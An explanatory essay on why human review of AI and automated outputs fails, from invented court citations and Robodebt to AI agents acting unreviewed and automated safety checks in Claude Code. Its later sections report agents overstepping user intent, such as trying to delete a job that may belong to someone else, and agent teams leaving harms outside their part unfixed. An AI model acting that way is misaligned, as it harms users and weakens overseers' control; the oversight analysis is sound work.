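Few organisations re-investigate a random sample of finished decisions, so most of what the public knows about failed reviews comes from errors that outsiders noticed. These cases don't reveal how often reviewers catch errors, but they can show whether anyone was supposed to check an output, whether that person could see the error, and whether they had the time, the authority and a reason to object. They also show who bore the consequences when nobody objected.

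### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have cited cases invented by AI, even though a lawyer who signs a court filing has to check it and invented cases are among the easiest AI errors to find, because no legal database contains them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the citations, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

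Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, started this database in April 2025. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. By late November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. The recent figures may still rise as more decisions come to light.

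Many of these cases had no professional reviewer. People representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn that the blogger Simon Willison quoted in October 2025. These litigants had no colleague to check their work and may not have known that a chatbot could invent a court case.

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a large and prominent Wall Street law firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for hallucinations in an emergency motion. Opposing lawyers had found them. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that, according to the firm, its staff had not followed its AI policies and its separate citation review had also missed the errors. Time may have been short because the motion was an emergency filing.

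A false citation can also get past several readers. A lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited two non-existent cases in an extradition dispute. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that a junior barrister repeated them in a second document, and that nobody noticed them when the court decided whether to let the appeal proceed. The same barrister later questioned them, shortly before the other side did. Each reader may have assumed that an earlier one had looked the cases up.

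Newer errors are harder to spot. In February 2026 a US appeals court observed that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). A reviewer who looks up the case cited for a false quotation will find that it exists, and has to read it to discover that the judge never wrote the quoted words. Charlotin's count could therefore have fallen partly because opponents and judges are missing errors.

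Penalties vary widely. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Another barred a lawyer from the case and required him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, Law360 reported in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Opponents and courts also lose time looking for cases that do not exist, and clients may have to find another lawyer.

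### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited books that do not exist and quoted a judge's order in words the order does not contain.

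Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the government later released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. Near the end of the project, its staff used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the software a full list of sources and the draft citations. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking all outputs against source materials, but their review corrected some errors and missed others.

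These reviewers had the authority to change the text and a list to check it against. They may have expected a formatting tool to adjust punctuation, not replace sources. The first invented book, for example, replaced a real paper by the same academic and two colleagues.

The client's staff also looked at the footnotes. Three days before the final version, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", most of them broken links, according to emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI*. Checking links could not expose the invented books, because their footnotes had none. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte later acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling the client about AI, so officials had less reason to wonder whether the sources existed.

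Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, alerted the media. After journalists called, the department checked each citation and marked it "accurate" or "review required", which it could have done before publishing the report.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back in a letter that it released separately. Deloitte repaid about that amount, or 22% of the contract's original value. The firm says the corrections do not affect its findings. Deloitte also told the finance department that it had explained the cause of the errors to its client after they came to light, but the client said nobody had told it about the AI.

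### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police recommended keeping fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had to consider the recommendation. The force's written report for the group's meeting on 24 October referred to a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. An interviewee from the force told inspectors that the reference came from a search with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, according to the chief inspector of constabulary's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

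Several people could have caught this error by checking the match, which would have taken a minute. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Senior officers approved inaccurate statements, and the advisory group received them.

The advisory group had the authority to reject the recommendation, but it relied on the police for expertise. The parliamentary inquiry report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) concluded that the group should have challenged the evidence more, because much of what the police described was on the public record.

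The invented match did not cause the original ban, which the group advised on 16 October, eight days before it saw the written report. However, the group was supposed to reconsider the matter from scratch on the 24th. The committee found that Copilot had also supplied some false claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, and that some of these had reached the group's chair by 10 October. Cooke notes that officers did not repeat the inaccuracies when they briefed the group on the 16th. It is therefore uncertain how much the AI affected the decision.

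People also made errors. The force reported that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, a number the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Cooke and the committee both blame confirmation bias. Officers who already expected trouble from Maccabi's fans had little reason to question a claim that supported this view, whether it came from a colleague or from Copilot.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice told MPs that the force had not used AI. The committee concluded that he did not know this was untrue, because the use of Copilot was unauthorised and staff had not initially told him about it. It still criticised him for failing to find out.

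Maccabi's fans missed the match, and the force damaged its relations with local Jewish residents. Guildford stepped down with almost £60,000, according to Wood's *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (2026). In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

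### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay years of childcare benefits. One of its tools was a self-learning model that scored applications by risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores by hand. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

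The officials who reviewed the files were badly placed to notice the bias. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they did not learn why an application had a high score. Even an official who knew would have seen only the files the model had selected, with no comparable sample of files it had not selected. An official could clear a parent after examining her file, but her nationality had already made her file more likely to be examined.

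Officials also added bias themselves. The data protection authority found that they had used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud.

Much of the harm came from decisions unrelated to the model. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee criticised an all-or-nothing rule under which a parent who could not prove a small part of her childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. The committee blamed parliament, ministers and the courts as well as the tax authority. Removing nationality from the model would have changed whom officials examined, but parents with a minor gap in their paperwork would still have had to repay everything.

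In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one group investigation and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and she could not reverse the decisions herself.

Some families had lived with the debts for years by December 2020, when the government offered each affected parent at least €30,000. The government resigned over the affair the following month.

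### American health insurers

Patients sued Cigna, a large American health insurer, in 2023, alleging that its PxDx software automatically rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination required by California law. The software checks the code for a patient's treatment against the codes for diagnoses that Cigna accepts as a reason for it. If the patients are right about the law and the facts, the lack of review was itself a violation, even if every denial was medically correct.

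ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had signed off in batches on denials from the company's PxDx software. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to learn whether a patient's records explain an unusual treatment. Cigna has disputed the reporting and describes PxDx as a simple tool, not AI, that speeds up payment for routine procedures.

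No court has decided whether the patients' account is true. In March 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed six patients' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, while allowing them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

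A similar lawsuit accuses UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut off care for older patients after they leave hospital. The families who sued say the program overrode doctors' decisions (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth says it does not use the program to decide what it covers (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In 2023, the news site STAT reported that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. If that is accurate, reviewers who disagreed with the program put their jobs at risk.

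The families' complaint alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these denials but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At roughly those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Patients presumably appeal the denials that look most wrong, so the share of wrong denials among the other 99,800 could be much lower than 90%. In this example, the appeals alone show only that between 0.18% and 99.98% of all the denials were wrong.

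The UnitedHealth case is also unresolved. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to produce documents, granting six of the families' seven requests in whole or in part. In August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against the claim that patients had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

If the allegations are true, a doctor's approval at either company gave patients little protection. The patients had to pay for care themselves, go without it or appeal.

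### Robodebt, where the government removed the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule, not AI, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It shows what can happen when an agency stops checking outputs against other evidence.

Benefits in Australia depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. Before 2015, when the records differed from what a person had declared, an officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the software divided the recorded income evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual earnings unless they proved otherwise.

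Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and correctly declares no income while she receives benefits. The software averages her pay over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It then treats the A$13,000 assigned to her time on benefits as undeclared income and issues a debt. Payslips would show the error, but the government now expected recipients to find them, sometimes years later.

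The number of these investigations rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In November 2019, in the Amato case, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. (Deloitte's report misquoted the order from this case six years later.) The government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, an official public inquiry, described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

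The earlier check worked because officers could bring in facts that the software lacked. An officer who only looked at the averaged figure before signing would have caught almost nothing, because the arithmetic was correct. Staff still noticed the problem after the change. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her department's leaders in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts, but she had no power to stop it.

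### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, this person protects the system and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where confusing instruments contributed to the operators' mistakes but early accounts focused on the operators.

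The cases here match her description only in part. The lawyers who filed invented citations did take the blame, but most had real control, since they chose to use the software, could look up each case and did not have to file the document. A Delaware judge took one lawyer's limited control into account. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with false citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third accepted responsibility but was not penalized, because he had received the brief at the last minute.

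The CPS's explanation of its error was closer to Elish's pattern. The Law Gazette reports that the CPS told the court the "operative cause was human error in the failure to verify". That may well be accurate, but it draws attention to one lawyer and away from why no later check stopped the citations. However, the CPS also reviewed its internal processes.

At West Midlands Police, the investigation includes the staff member who allegedly ran the searches, but the chief constable lost his job. In the Deloitte case, the firm paid. The Dutch affair led the government to resign. In the benefits cases, most of the harm fell on the public rather than on the officials who handled the files. Elish's image of an operator absorbing the impact does not capture that harm.

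However, famous cases are a biased test of her idea. A scandal becomes famous partly because journalists and legislators look beyond the person who signed. When a caseworker approves one wrong refusal, her manager may reprimand her without changing her target for letters per hour, and nobody outside the office will hear about it.

### Should the person who signs answer for it?

Many lawyers would hold a professional responsible for a document they sign, rather than see them as a victim of the system. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales held that a lawyer who uses AI for research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. The legal writer Bryan Garner goes further, arguing that uncritical reliance on an invented case implies that the lawyer has given up exercising judgement, not just been careless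 through haste.

There are good arguments for this view. A client or a judge can't inspect the model, so they have to be able to rely on the lawyer's signature. A lawyer who could blame the software would also have less reason to check its output. The lawyer, unlike a benefits claimant, also profits from the time the software saves.

The comparison with a trainee has limits. A supervisor can ask a trainee where she found a case, and a trainee who invents one risks her career. The supervisor also learns over months which tasks the trainee does badly, but a provider can change an AI model overnight.

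The argument also depends on whether the person who signs controls the conditions of her work. A partner in a law firm can postpone a filing or hire somebody to check it. A doctor who must approve thousands of denials a day can refuse to sign, but she can't give herself more time. Holding her responsible might persuade her to refuse, and she surely knows she hasn't read the files. If her employer can replace her with somebody less scrupulous, patients will gain little unless the employer is liable too. The judges in *Ayinde* relied on individual duty but also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

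### Why scandals cannot give an error rate

Charlotin's database does not record invented cases that lawyers delete before filing, so it cannot show what share of them review catches. If one office produces 400 wrong drafts and corrects 390, while another produces 20 and corrects 10, each sends out 10 wrong letters and could cause the same scandal, even though the first office caught 97.5% of its wrong drafts and the second only 50%.

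The database has no denominator either, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepare with AI. If the number were one million, 2,334 bad filings would be about 0.23% of them, and if it were 100 million, about 0.002%. Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were many cases, "all things considered". He also finds American cases more easily than others because American court records are more accessible.

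Some errors are far more likely than others to become public. In court, an opponent has a financial reason to look up every citation. Readers of Deloitte's report included academics who knew the literature, and one could confirm that she had never written the books attributed to her. A claimant who is wrongly refused has no such help, so the large number of legal cases doesn't mean that lawyers check less carefully than caseworkers.

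Errors also look easier to catch in hindsight than they were. An officer reading the report had no reason to single out the sentence about the match against West Ham, though it seems absurd to someone who knows the match never happened. Deloitte's reviewers had to find a few invented works among well over a hundred footnotes, most of them accurate.

An organisation can learn more if it checks work that nobody has complained about. After the CPS discovered its false citations, managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problems, Legal Futures reports. If the managers would have recognised every error, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of the lawyer's cases had one. Some of those cases may not have involved AI, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the lawyer checked AI output. Deloitte told the government that its staff had caught some of the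 AI's errors and missed others. If it had published both numbers, anyone could have calculated the staff's detection rate, which would have been a more useful figure.

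## AI agents whose outputs take effect without review

In most of the failures that became public, a person had to sign, file or publish the AI's output before it did any harm. An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a series of actions toward a goal, may act without that person. Suppose the benefits office replaces its drafting model with an agent that reads the claim, requests the tax record, updates the file, sends the letter and starts the payment. Caseworkers could correct the model's drafts before they were used, but the agent's mistaken payment may reach somebody's account before anyone reviews it.

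*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a model's output from an agent's decision and its action. In a benefits office, for example, an income figure is an output, treating the claimant as ineligible is a decision, and stopping her payments is an action. Limiting which data a system can read does not control its actions, so the book calls for "action control", which limits, at the moment an agent acts, the tools it may use and what it may do with them.

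Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. In one, a user asked Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, to cancel "my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although the job could have been someone else's. A chatbot that misunderstood the request in the same way would have given a wrong answer that the user could ignore.

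Steps that look harmless individually can also be harmful in sequence. The benefits office changes claimants' bank details and releases back payments every day. An agent that does one and then the other could send a claimant's money to a stranger, and a caseworker who approved each request separately might see nothing odd in either.

### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. At that rate, an agent that took 20 steps on each of the office's 10,000 monthly claims would make at least one error on about 1,800 of them. To complete 99% of claims without an error, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

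The formula is too pessimistic if the agent corrects its own mistakes. But one mistake can also cause others. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of an agent that makes up an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock.

Agents can also complete longer tasks than before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

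The 27 hours measure how difficult the task is, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that the times are those of a newcomer to the project. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true figure for 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

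### How often people approve agents' requests

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic had earlier reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

Most requests were probably safe, so even a careful user would have approved most of them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands. They may also have rejected some plans because they had changed their minds about what they wanted, rather than because they had found a mistake.

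People give AI agents more control as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). Anthropic notes that some of them may simply have changed a default setting they disliked.

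To find out whether users who click "approve" would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make an automated check the default. Still, the study measured a detection rate directly. Its design, with one planted error among many ordinary requests, is closer to real work than the experiments in which a third or more of the outputs were wrong.

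### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA describes an agent by its action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the actions the agent can take, which depend on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that follows a strict procedure but can make payments has little autonomy but can still do a lot of damage, much more than one that plans its own work but can only read public documents.

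The framework has four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What needs a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only the most critical steps, such as a payment over a fixed limit, and cases where something has failed |
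| Agent operates, human observes | Nothing, though someone may audit the actions later |

An organisation chooses a level by considering how likely the agent is to go wrong and how much harm it could do. Errors are more likely when the agent has more autonomy or more complex tasks, and more harmful when it can access sensitive data or take actions that are hard to reverse.

IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. Where an agent's actions need human approval, it recommends auditing how often reviewers reject or change them and how quickly they respond, because few rejections or very fast responses may mean reviewers are approving actions without properly checking them.

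### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

American regulators left agents out of the model risk guidance they issued in April 2026. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title uses the term that replaced "artificial intelligence" under an executive order. The term now covers even conventional credit-scoring models and does not mean that the systems outperform people.

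The OCC suggests grading risk by the potential consequences of a failure, the transfer of agency (how much the bank lets the system do by itself) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

The OCC's framework for banks has sixteen components, including permitted uses, testing, and a bank's ability to contain and recover from a failure. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's description of human-on-the-loop control as active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee with a stop button does not meet that description if the agent finishes its transactions before she can read them.

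None of this binds the banks. The law firm points out that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, though it does show what examiners may ask about. A bank that lets an agent make payments without approval breaks no rule in it. (The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.)

### Keeping approval for consequential actions

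One approach is to require human approval only for agent actions that could do serious harm or cannot be undone. IMDA's examples include making payments, permanently deleting data, sending messages and making final decisions in health care or law. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its work.

At Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, an AI agent handles about 60% of internal IT requests, including password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits some of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

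Requiring fewer approvals can save a lot of time. If the benefits agent asked for approval at each of its 20 steps, caseworkers would get 200,000 requests a month, which would take about 1,700 hours at 30 seconds each. Approving only the final decision on each claim would take 500 hours at three minutes each, long enough for caseworkers to open the file.

Fewer requests might also keep people more alert, but Anthropic's testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so the requests would have to be easier to judge as well. Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects, before it asks for approval. That should help users who can't read the command, although they then depend on the explanation being right.

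This approach also requires someone to decide in advance which actions are consequential. If the office classed a change of bank details as routine, nobody would examine it until the agent asked to release the payment. The caseworker would then need to see in the request that the agent had changed the details ten minutes earlier.

### Limits, records and the means to undo

An organisation can instead drop most approvals and restrict what the agent can do. IMDA recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. It prefers limits built into the software over written instructions, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction but cannot use a tool the system blocks.

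Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources chooses which employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits and records every step. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details, so it cannot leak them.

Such limits reduce harm even if nobody notices the error, which makes them a better first line of defence than a reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven. However, they do not stop an agent from doing something permitted but wrong. A ceiling on the total, for example, would not stop an agent from paying two employees each other's expenses. The benefits agent needs the power to refuse claims, so no restriction on its tools can block wrong refusals without also blocking right ones.

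When an agent's outputs take effect without review, people have to find the errors in the records and reverse them. This works well for a password reset, and Dayos lets its agent act alone only where somebody can undo the result. A benefits office can reinstate a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Auditing every two weeks may therefore be often enough for password resets but not nearly often enough for benefits that people need to pay rent.

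### Letting AI systems do the checking

Anthropic has replaced most approvals in Claude Code with an automated check. The software allows actions it classifies as safe, such as reading a file, and sends riskier ones to a model that can block them. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to consult the user.

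The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap with the testers:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the check would have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

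The check did somewhat worse on real incidents. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history.

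The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasons for them. Anthropic removed the reasons because a persuasive one could lead the checking model to allow a bad action, and the model performed worse when they were included. A caseworker who reads an AI model's reasoning before opening the case file could be swayed in a similar way.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. The company still advises manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

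### Teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents that review each other's work is safer than a single AI checker, using five Claude models. In one task, agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

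In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An organisation therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team will behave as the model did when tested alone.

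Requiring a reviewer to approve each part of the work did not reliably close the gap. It made little difference whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager, or whether they had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to someone else to act. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data. When they found that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it if the fault lay outside their part. On the sepsis task, single agents had a 24-point advantage over teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

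The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but one model still fell 8 points short on the news task.

The researchers chose tasks with conflicting goals and tested only Claude models, so ordinary work may produce smaller gaps. Their results are compatible with Anthropic's, because the check in Claude Code has a single job and can block an action, while the reviewers in the teams mostly looked after one part each. If the benefits office used separate agents to read documents, calculate income and write letters, it should have one checker compare the final decision with the original file.

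### Output checks that still matter

Some of an agent's outputs are worth checking because later steps depend on them. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth came from, and a person checks the figures taken from income and financial documents before the process continues. In the benefits office, confirming the claimant's income before the agent uses it would keep a wrong figure out of the decision, the letter and the payment.

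Messages also need a check before they leave the organisation, because it cannot take back what the recipient has read. A policy filter can hold back a letter that contains another person's medical history, whether a caseworker or an agent is about to send it. The office still has to compare groups across many cases to detect bias, and a complete record of the agent's actions would supply the data.

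Tests before release have to cover the steps an agent takes as well as its final output. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent uses the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions. It also recommends repeating the tests, because agents do not always behave the same way. An agent that opened a file it had no right to see could still calculate the correct benefit and pass a test that checks only the final figure.

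Reviewing finished work has the same weakness. Nuro, one of Anthropic's customers, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the resulting code in the morning. They can reject bad code before anyone uses it. But if an agent deleted somebody else's data, the code might still look good, and the engineers would have to read the record of the agent's actions to discover the deletion.
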